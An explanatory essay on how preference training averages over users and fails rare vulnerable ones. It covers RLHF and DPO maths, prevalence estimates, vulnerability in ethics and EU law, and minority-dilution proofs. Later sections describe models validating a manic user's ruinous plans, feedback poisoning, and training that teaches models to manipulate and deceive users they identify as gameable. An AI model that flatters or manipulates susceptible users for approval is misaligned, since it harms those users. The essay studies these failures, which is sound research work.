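# Aligning AI models for rare, vulnerable users rather than the average user

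## How chat models learn from preferences, and how rare the users at risk are

A chat model is a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, which its developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. Much of the further training relies on human judgements about which answers are better, and developers usually reduce those judgements to averages, as they do with test results. The "average user" such a model serves is a notional person who represents the mean over all the people or conversations scored. The mean is a sensible guide for most purposes. If a change improves coding help or travel advice a little for almost everyone, the average rises and hardly anyone is worse off.

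The difficulty is with the tail of users, the small share of people on whom a model's behaviour has the worst effects. An answer that would not harm most readers can seriously harm someone who is slipping into a delusion or planning suicide. Because such people are few, what happens to them barely changes an average taken over all users.

### Learning from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text. Its developer then trains it on good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage requires preference data, which consists of people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers can collect this data in bulk.

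Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, set out the standard mathematics. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer, and suppose that every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good people find it. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

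Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. They choose the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3.

Nobody can observe these rewards directly. The developer therefore trains a reward model, usually another language model adapted to output a score, to estimate them from the preference data $D$. Training minimizes the loss

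$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The loss is small when the winner gets the higher score by a wide margin, and large when the scores rank the pair the wrong way round. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no human has read, and it stands in for human judgement during the rest of training.

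In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ denotes the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ denotes the same model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Training includes this penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to the kinds of answer that people compared. Without the penalty, training could push the chat model towards strange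 answers that score highly but that nobody wants.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known exact solution, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimize directly on the preference data:

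$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In words, training makes the winning answer more likely and the losing answer less likely, relative to the starting model.

Many developers now supplement human comparisons with training material they generate from written principles. Human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. They add that most preference data capture what people like in the short term, which may differ from what serves them over months.

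### Where the average enters

The $\mathbb{E}$ in the reward model's loss and in the DPO loss is an average that weights every comparison equally, so a group of people influences the result in proportion to how many comparisons it supplied. The reward $r(x,y)$ also takes no account of who is asking, except through what the prompt reveals. Ramesh and colleagues point out that when groups disagree, the fitted model tends to follow the majority.

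RLHF also averages over prompts. If one prompt in ten thousand comes from a person in crisis, the quality of the answers to such prompts counts for one ten-thousandth of the training objective. Some developers change this weighting by choosing the prompts differently. But the objective has no separate term for how much is at stake in a conversation, so the stakes count only as far as the raters' choices happen to reflect them.

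Testing usually works the same way. The developer runs the model on $n$ prompts, gives each answer a score $s_i$, and reports the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$. Suppose a model passes on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, but on the remaining one it encourages a man in a manic episode to give away his savings. It scores 99.99%, the same as a model whose only failure was a wrong date in a history answer.

The mix of ordinary use makes the problem worse, because much of it consists of conversations in which little can go wrong for the user personally. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs or that the user hands over value judgements or personal decisions to the model. Software development accounted for about 40% of Claude conversations, and fewer than 1% of those showed this potential at a moderate or severe level.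 The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which were a much smaller part of the traffic.

### Red-teaming and model judges

Red-teaming can find rare failures because testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes similar tests. The company assembled three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each, covering mental health, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, choosing examples likely to draw out bad answers. On the mental health set, an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, met the company's guidelines in 92% of its answers, compared with 27% for the previous version. The updated model scored 91% on suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, and 97% on emotional reliance, up from 50%.

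OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because the test cases are unusually hard. A failure rate of 8% here therefore does not mean that 8% of distressed users get a bad answer. Each result is also an average over cases the testers chose, so it does not count any kind of user they did not think of.

Grading thousands of long conversations by hand is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly give the work to another language model. This model judge receives the conversation and written criteria, and returns a grade. Its grades are useful only to the extent that they agree with those of competent people, which developers need to check. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and compared a sample with human ratings. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of the human rating. This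 is a loose standard on a four-step scale, since a judge that answers "moderate" where a person answered "severe" still passes. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had first filtered out irrelevant conversations. A check of that filter found that it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones, so roughly a tenth never reached the judge.

Human ratings are not very consistent either. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 answers in serious mental health situations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This disagreement limits how exact any judge, human or model, can be, because people set the standard it is measured against.

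### How many users show signs of risk

In the same publication, in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The product had some 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts these percentages to 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two.

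ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly use at more than 900 million people in February. In September, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (Rocha, 2026) reported a figure of 1.2 billion from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The last column below is a projection that applies the old shares to the new total, and it holds only if the shares have stayed the same.

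| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (a wider category, including implicit signs) | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

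People who sample conversations for training or testing will find signs of difficulty less often if they pick messages at random than if they pick users, because most of what a person in difficulty writes to a chatbot shows no sign of it. In a given week, about 70 in 100,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only about 10 in 100,000 messages do.

The rows cannot be added up, because some people show more than one kind of sign. At 800 million users, the number of separate people is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they hardly overlap.

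Each estimate is also uncertain because, as in screening for rare diseases, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. As an invented example, suppose that 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It flags 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so a naive count would put the share at 0.16% instead of 0.07%. A developer that knows the detector's error rates can correct for this, but with events this rare, a small mistake in those rates changes the estimate a lot. OpenAI acknowledges both points, and says that its figures may change materially as its methods and its users change. The estimates can also be too low, because they miss people who are unwell but write nothing that reveals it, and a weekly share leaves out people whose crisis falls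 in another week.

OpenAI produced these prevalence estimates itself, and outsiders have had little to check them against. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, on the weakness of company disclosures: firms are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company." OpenAI published the estimates alongside an announcement that answers falling short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less frequent, a relative figure that doesn't show how many such answers remain. The estimates may still be right, since a company is unlikely to invent half a million users in possible crisis.

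Sharma and colleagues provide newer numbers from another developer. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found markers of severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. Severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality, which covers the model confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, appeared in 0.076%. This is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, whereas the 0.076% is a share of conversations, based on what the model did in them, and one person can have many conversations in a week. The researchers estimate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

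Signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts in a conversation are not enough for a diagnosis. A novelist may write like someone with delusions, and a tired person may say things about dying that a clinician would interpret differently after a short conversation. Such signs also don't prove that the model did any harm, because among hundreds of millions of users, some would be ill whatever software they used. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own research, which primarily measures the potential for harm rather than confirmed harm.

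Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study of clinical records at one large medical center, where 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. One center's cases can't show how common the problem is among users in general, and they leave out everyone who never sought treatment. But the finding suggests that many of those affected had no earlier psychotic episode on record that could have warned them or a developer.

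Users at risk are a small share of all users but a large number of people, and the harm that chat models cause them is still poorly measured. Some want different answers from the majority, and a developer could learn what they need by asking them. Others approve of the answer that harms them, as a person with a delusion may welcome its confirmation, so asking them more often would make matters worse. How much should these users count when a developer trains a model and decides whether it is fit for release?

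## What it means for a user to be vulnerable

The number of users who count as vulnerable depends heavily on the definition. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, defines vulnerable customers as those who are "especially susceptible to harm" because of their personal circumstances. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* lists examples such as poor health, new caring responsibilities, little resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and weak literacy or numeracy. In the regulator's October 2020 survey, 53% of adults had at least one such characteristic, whereas each of the groups in OpenAI's estimates was well under 1% of users. A developer that used the FCA's definition would give extra weight to about half of all adults, and so would still be training for something close to the average user.

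A narrower definition concerns a user's susceptibility to a particular answer. Let $h(y,u)$ be the expected harm of answer $y$ to user $u$, which accounts for both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A user is susceptible to that answer if $h(y,u)$ is much larger than it is for most other people. As an invented example, suppose an enthusiastic reply to a business plan leads one in 10,000 ordinary readers to make a ruinous decision, but one in 50 readers who are in a manic episode. The same reply is then 200 times as dangerous for a reader in a manic episode.

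Because the comparison looks at how the same answer affects different users, it leaves out answers that are dangerous to everybody, such as a wrong dose for a common medicine. It also makes susceptibility specific to certain kinds of answer. A recovering alcoholic may be susceptible to a cocktail recipe but no more at risk than anyone else from tax advice. Susceptibility can last a lifetime or a few days. How much greater the harm must be for a user to count as vulnerable is a matter of choice, since risk has no natural cut-off.

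### Four conditions that people run together

"Vulnerable" often covers three conditions besides susceptibility. A user may belong to a preference minority, whose members want different answers from most people and are fair judges of their own interests. A user may have a disability, which EU law defines as a long-term impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders full participation in society. (Disability scholars disagree about how much of the problem lies in the impairment and how much in the barriers.) Or the model may give a user less accurate or less useful answers than it gives other people with the same need.

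Each of the four can occur alone. Someone whose partner has just died may be easy to hurt, but have no disability, like the same kind of reply as most people, and get answers of the usual quality. A programmer who wants code without explanation has an unusual preference, but if the model complies, none of the other three need apply. A wheelchair user who needs a spreadsheet formula has a disability that doesn't affect the conversation. And if a model answers less accurately when a question is written in hesitant English, a person who asks about a train refund that way gets a worse answer despite wanting the same thing as a fluent writer. That person need not have a disability or be more easily harmed by a mistake than others.

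The conditions often overlap. The same user who writes hesitant English and asks about a medicine may be unable to check the reply against the leaflet in the box, and so be susceptible to errors that a fluent reader would catch. But the remedies differ. Users who get bad service need better answers, and users with unusual preferences need a model that follows those preferences. Only susceptibility gives a developer a reason to withhold something that the user asks for and likes.

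### What vulnerability obliges other people to do

Philosophers writing about vulnerability have mainly asked what it requires of others. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we owe special duties to everyone who is vulnerable to our actions and choices, whether or not we agreed to those duties. A more common view is that special duties come from promises, contracts and family ties, and that strangers are owed only what remains once those duties are met. As *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) explains, Goodin takes vulnerability to mean being susceptible to harm to one's interests, and he holds that a person is always vulnerable to particular agents and particular threats. On his account, the more one party can affect another's interests, the greater its responsibility to protect them. Parents, for example, have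 special duties to a child because the child's welfare depends so heavily on what they do.

If Goodin's argument extends to companies, a developer's responsibility to a user increases with how much that user depends on the model. Someone who also discusses a plan with friends and a doctor is less vulnerable to the model's answer than someone who has told nobody else. The developer would therefore owe more to the isolated user, even though both accepted the same terms of service.

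A standard objection is that everyone depends on others for something, so a duty to protect the vulnerable sets no priorities. Goodin replies that the principle is "first and foremost an argument for aiding those in dire need." This helps, but someone must still decide which needs are dire. Rogers and colleagues reject Goodin's claim that how the vulnerability arose makes no difference. This matters for chatbots because one lonely user may have been lonely before using the chatbot, while another gave up friends for it. Goodin would have the developer protect both equally. Rogers and colleagues, following the philosopher Eva Kittay, hold that the cause affects both who is responsible and what kind of response is fitting.

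Florencia Luna, a medical research ethicist, opposes treating vulnerability as a label for whole populations. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American document on research with human subjects, used such labels for racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. Rogers and colleagues write that the lists of vulnerable groups grew until nearly everyone was on them, and that they encouraged people to see whole groups as incapable of looking after themselves. They add that researchers excluded children, pregnant women and people with mental illnesses from studies to protect them, which left doctors with too little evidence about how to treat these groups.

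Luna proposes the metaphor of layers instead, and returns to it in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2019). A person can have several layers of vulnerability at once, and circumstances can add or remove one without affecting the rest. A student living alone might acquire one layer on losing a job and another on ceasing to sleep, then lose both within months. The weakness of this account is that a list of layers doesn't show which to deal with first. *Vulnerability in practice*, a later paper by Victor, Luna and colleagues, partly addresses this by adding the ideas of triggers, which turn a dormant layer into actual harm, and cascading effects, in which one layer sets off others. Sleeplessness in someone prone to mania would deserve early attention because it could both trigger an episode and lead to other layers of vulnerability.

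Rogers and colleagues classify vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances and may be brief or lasting. In their example, a flood drives a family from its home. The family will soon recover if it has insurance and government help, but may never recover in a poor country without either. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, and also from well-meant responses that make matters worse. A chatbot could create it by encouraging a lonely person to stop seeing other people, as could a crude safeguard that answers every mention of grief with a helpline number and a refusal to continue.

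A person can be vulnerable in more than one of these ways. Mania, for instance, may have an inherent cause and a situational trigger, and a chatbot's praise may then make it worse. Rogers and colleagues accept this overlap because they want to trace where a vulnerability comes from and so what would reduce it. They also add a condition that Goodin's principle lacks, which is that help should, wherever possible, restore people's capacity to run their own lives. Without that condition, a duty to protect people can easily be used to justify overruling them.

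### Where European law draws the line

A court has to decide whether a company broke the law, so it cannot leave vulnerability as a matter of degree. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) starts from the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect." *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (Ondrejová, 2025) explains that judges decide how a reasonably careful person would have reacted to a practice, without counting how many people it misled. The average consumer is therefore not a statistical mean, whereas the average user of a chat model reflects whoever is in the data, careful or not.

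Under Article 5(2), a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to "materially distort" the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice does this if it impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a transaction they would not otherwise have made. If a trader aims the practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group.

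Article 5(3) extends this to groups the trader may never have targeted. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product. The vulnerability must come from mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader must have been able to foresee the effect. Ondrejová notes that neither intent nor actual harm is necessary, and that "clearly identifiable" is hard to apply because nobody can say exactly when old age begins. The court then assesses the practice from the perspective of the group's average member, so a practice that harms only the group's most fragile members can still be lawful.

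The Directive concerns economic decisions, such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. It plausibly covers a companion app that pleads with a lonely subscriber not to cancel, but probably not a chatbot that confirms a delusion without selling anything by doing so.

Article 5(3) also doesn't mention temporary misfortune. Article 9(c) does, but only as one factor in deciding whether a sales practice is aggressive, and only when the trader knows of the misfortune. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Directive with a regulation that keeps its substance. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new Article 5(3) would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. Britain widened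 its own definition of vulnerability in 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2024). A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes going further by making it a breach of professional diligence to exploit "digital vulnerability", which would shift attention from the consumer's traits to the trader's conduct.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies when the exploitation aims to materially distort behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm need not be economic. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

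*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define "vulnerabilities" broadly to include cognitive and emotional weaknesses, but protect only a closed list of groups. Poverty counts, and temporary unemployment or debt may count. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. The guidelines also distinguish exploiting vulnerable people from serving them poorly. An app that blind people cannot operate does not exploit their blindness. A system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them either, but the provider does exploit them if it knows the system is discriminating unlawfully and is likely to cause serious harm, and fails to correct it.

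Article 5(1)(a) may still protect a lonely user. It bans manipulative and deceptive techniques whatever the victim's circumstances. Under this ban, regulators normally consider the average individual in the affected group, but they may examine a specific person's case when the manipulation is personalized. The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission observes that a system may learn to manipulate because training on human feedback "can be 'gamed'". The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the company took suitable precautions against likely harm.

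### Four hard cases

A user in a manic episode has slept three hours a night for a week and plans to borrow against the house to open four restaurants. The model calls the plan visionary, and the user loves the reply. This user is highly susceptible but not in a preference minority, since most people enjoy encouragement, and their thumbs-up looks like anyone else's. The Directive's reference to mental infirmity covers this user, but the Directive applies only if the model's maker is influencing a transaction connected with a product. The AI Act's ban could apply if the user has long-standing bipolar disorder, because that is a long-term impairment. A first episode, with no diagnosis, is harder to call a "disability", even though the danger is the same. Lawyers could also argue over whether praise the model gives everybody "exploits" this user. The Commission defines exploitation as objectively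 making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way, and does not require intent.

A user who is susceptible for three weeks after a bereavement shows the limits of any fixed list. Suppose this user asks in the second week for help selling the family home quickly. Brisk, competent help would suit almost anyone else, but this user may later regret the sale for years. Luna's layers describe this situational vulnerability well, because it begins with a death and later ends. Business Companion, a British guide for traders, also uses bereavement to illustrate how consumers "move in and out of periods of vulnerability." Grief is not on the current list in Article 5(3) of the Directive, though the proposed wording could cover it. It probably falls outside Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act for the same reason as loneliness. If a developer labelled this user's account as vulnerable, the label would be wrong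 after three weeks.

The recovering gambler asks how roulette odds work. A statistics student might send the identical message, and no reading of the words alone can tell the two apart. Nor does knowing about the addiction settle what the model should answer. A wheel with a single zero has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on one number pays 35 to 1, so the average result of a one-unit bet is

$$\frac{1}{37}\times 35-\frac{36}{37}\times 1=-\frac{1}{37}$$

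The player loses about 2.7% of each stake on average. Knowing that might strengthen the gambler's resolve, whereas a cheerful guide to the best bets might end months of abstinence. Refusing to discuss odds would withhold the useful answer along with the harmful one. An accurate explanation is hardly exploitation under either law. That would change if a betting company's chatbot followed the explanation with a free bet, because the Directive covers people who are particularly vulnerable to the product itself, and a bookmaker can foresee that some customers are addicted.

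A blind user who wants longer descriptions of images is disabled and in a preference minority, and a model that keeps its descriptions short serves this user badly. Being disabled and in a minority doesn't make the user susceptible to harm from longer descriptions, so the developer has no reason to doubt the request and should meet it. The same user may be susceptible to harm from other answers, such as a confident misreading of a medicine label, which a sighted person could check at a glance. To protect the user in such cases, the model should be more accurate and say when it is unsure, which the user would also want.

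### When approval is a poor guide to welfare

For the blind user, approval and welfare point the same way: the longer description is both the one this user prefers and the one that helps. For the user with mania they point in opposite directions. If $a(y,u)$ stands for how much a user approves of an answer and $w(y,u)$ for how good it is for them, then

$$a(\text{praise},u)>a(\text{caution},u)\quad\text{while}\quad w(\text{praise},u)<w(\text{caution},u)$$

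Preference data from such a user record only the first inequality. This feedback is gameable, meaning that a model can win the user's approval by harmful means. Training on it would teach the model to praise the restaurants more warmly.

Developers still have reason to consider what susceptible people say they want. The bereaved user may well prefer a reply that suggests waiting a month before selling. The gambler may have asked the model last week never to discuss betting, and that earlier preference has a good claim to prevail over the gambler's wish to discuss it now. A person's approval is suspect only for the kinds of answer they are susceptible to, and even then an outsider can be wrong about what is good for them. Rogers and colleagues' warning about paternalism applies especially to a company that has never met the user.

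There is better evidence of a user's welfare than a thumbs-up. A person who has recovered from a manic episode can say whether the model's encouragement helped, clinicians can judge the conversation, and debts or hospital admissions show some of what happened afterwards. All of this evidence takes longer to arrive and costs far more to collect.

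## What averaged feedback does to rare users

Developers rely heavily on users' approval because it is much easier to collect than evidence of their welfare. Averaging that approval can fail rare users in two ways. The first is dilution, where a small group's preferences have almost no effect on the trained model, which then treats the group's members like everyone else. This mainly hurts people with minority preferences, whose feedback deserves more weight. The second is targeting, where the model picks up clues about who is writing and learns to treat a few people in a way that harms them but wins their approval. Giving more weight to feedback from these susceptible users makes the harm worse, because their feedback can be gamed.

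### Dilution

Before proposing a way to train for the worst-served group, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what a single reward model learns from people who disagree. Suppose the raters fall into groups, and group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons. For a given prompt and pair of answers, let $p_u$ be the probability that a member of group $u$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. A comparison drawn at random from the pooled data then favours $y_1$ with probability

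$$p^*=\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$$

The reward model has no information about which group a comparison came from. If it gives $y_1$ a probability $q$ of winning, its average loss on this pair is

$$L(q)=-\,p^*\log q-(1-p^*)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^*/q=(1-p^*)/(1-q)$, and the only solution is $q=p^*$. The reward model therefore learns the mixture of the groups' preferences, with each group weighted by its size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learned gap between the two rewards is

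$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

Rewards can reproduce the mixture of users' preferences exactly for a single pair of answers. Across many answers, there may be no single set of rewards that does so, in which case training produces the closest fit.

As an invented example, suppose $y_1$ validates a risky plan and $y_2$ questions it. Of the raters, 99.93% prefer the validating answer with probability 0.7, and the other 0.07% prefer it with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is

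$$0.9993\times 0.7+0.0007\times 0.1=0.69958$$

Including the small group lowers the reward gap from $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.847$ to 0.845. The gap for the small group alone is $\log(0.1/0.9)=-2.197$, so the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order for these people.

The next stage of training exaggerates the majority's preference, so an answer that wins 70% of comparisons becomes the one the model gives almost every time. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the odds between two answers equal their starting odds multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model validates the plan about 4,700 times for every time it questions the plan. Without the small group, the figure would be about 4,800.

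The small group would have to supply a third of the comparisons to bring the gap to zero, since $\frac{2}{3}\times 0.7+\frac{1}{3}\times 0.1=0.5$. A developer could get the same result by counting each of the group's comparisons about 700 times.

### How much a minority loses

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how far the pooled reward lies from a minority's own. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a list of numbers that describes the answer and $\phi$ is a list of weights on those numbers. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit the pooled data, and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$ alone. Their Lemma 1 is

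$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $D$ is the maximum length of $\psi$, and $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group's preferences are. It is based on total variation distance, which for a choice between two answers is the difference between two groups' probabilities of picking the first. For some other group $j$, $\epsilon$ is the distance from $u$ to $j$ minus the largest distance from any remaining group to $j$. The lemma applies when $\epsilon$ is positive. When there are only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, which is 0.6 in the example above.

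For that example, the lemma shows that the two sets of weights are at least $0.15/D$ apart. They must be at least $1.52/D$ apart, about ten times the lemma's bound, because the two reward gaps differ by 3.04 and closer weights could not produce that difference.

Theorem 1 concerns the trained model instead of the reward. Its "alignment gap" compares two models by group $u$'s own reward, after subtracting the KL penalty. It is the score of a model trained for that group, minus the score of the model trained on the pooled reward. If $G_u$ stands for this gap, the theorem as printed is

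$$G_u\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_\psi\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{64\,L_\pi\,(\beta D)^2}$$

$\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from the answers' features, and it is large when the answers vary in every direction the features can describe. As before, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. $L_\pi$ limits how fast the logarithm of an answer's probability can change as the probability changes.

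The proof doesn't quite support the printed formula. It reaches an expression containing $\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|^2$, then inserts the lemma's bound without squaring it. With the square restored, $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ in the numerator becomes $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$. This weakens the bound because $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is less than 1. In the example, it falls from 0.60 to 0.36 when squared. The proof also drops the normalizing term $Z(x)$, which differs between the two rewards. The theorem is therefore more reliable for identifying what a minority's loss depends on than for estimating its size.

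Both results contain the factor $1-\eta(u)$, which is 0.90 for a group that supplies 10% of the data and 0.9993 for one that supplies 0.07%. By this measure, the larger group is almost as badly off as the smaller one.

An experiment in the same paper fits this pattern. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, one that preferred answers an elementary school student could easily understand and one that preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers trained a single reward model on various mixes of the two groups' ratings and measured how often its ranking of two answers matched each group's.

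| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. Most of the damage comes between 1:1 and 2:1, and after that the score for the minority is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained a language model on these rewards. At 10:1, GPT-4, judging by the minority's taste, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 45% of the time, so the training had made the model worse for that group. The two groups were designed to want opposite things. Real groups agree about most pairs of answers, so the loss to a real minority would usually be smaller.

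More weight would help a minority like this, because its members know what they want. But it would backfire if the 0.07% in the worked example were instead people in manic episodes, who prefer the validating answer with probability 0.9. In the pooled data they barely matter, and the gap rises from 0.847 to 0.848. Giving them a third of the weight would raise it to 1.19, and the model would validate risky plans even more readily. Dilution partly protects these users, since it keeps their approval from shaping the model.

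That protection is unreliable, partly because pooling doesn't always drown out a small number of ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments with small models, that a few hundred ratings from a single user could change a model's answers for everybody. The protection also disappears if the model can tell which users it is dealing with.

### When a model can tell users apart

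The calculations so far assume that the prompt reveals nothing about the user's group. Real conversations reveal a great deal. If a share $s$ of users is gameable and the rest are not, the training objective splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi)=(1-s)\,J_{\text{others}}(\pi)+s\,J_{\text{gameable}}(\pi)$$

A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of user must behave the same way towards both, and the larger group determines how. If the model can distinguish them, it can change its answers to gameable users without lowering the first term, so maximizing each term separately gives the highest total. A small $s$ may slow the discovery of harmful behaviour, but that behaviour still raises the total.

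This makes feedback from users riskier than feedback from paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the rater, so it can be rewarded only for tricks that work on raters in general. A user who presses thumbs-up has often just spent half an hour describing their life to the model, so it can also be rewarded for tricks that work on that particular kind of user.

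### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training really produces such behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, and trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, instead of from pairs of answers.

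The model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both. They repeated this with each new version until the ratings stopped rising.

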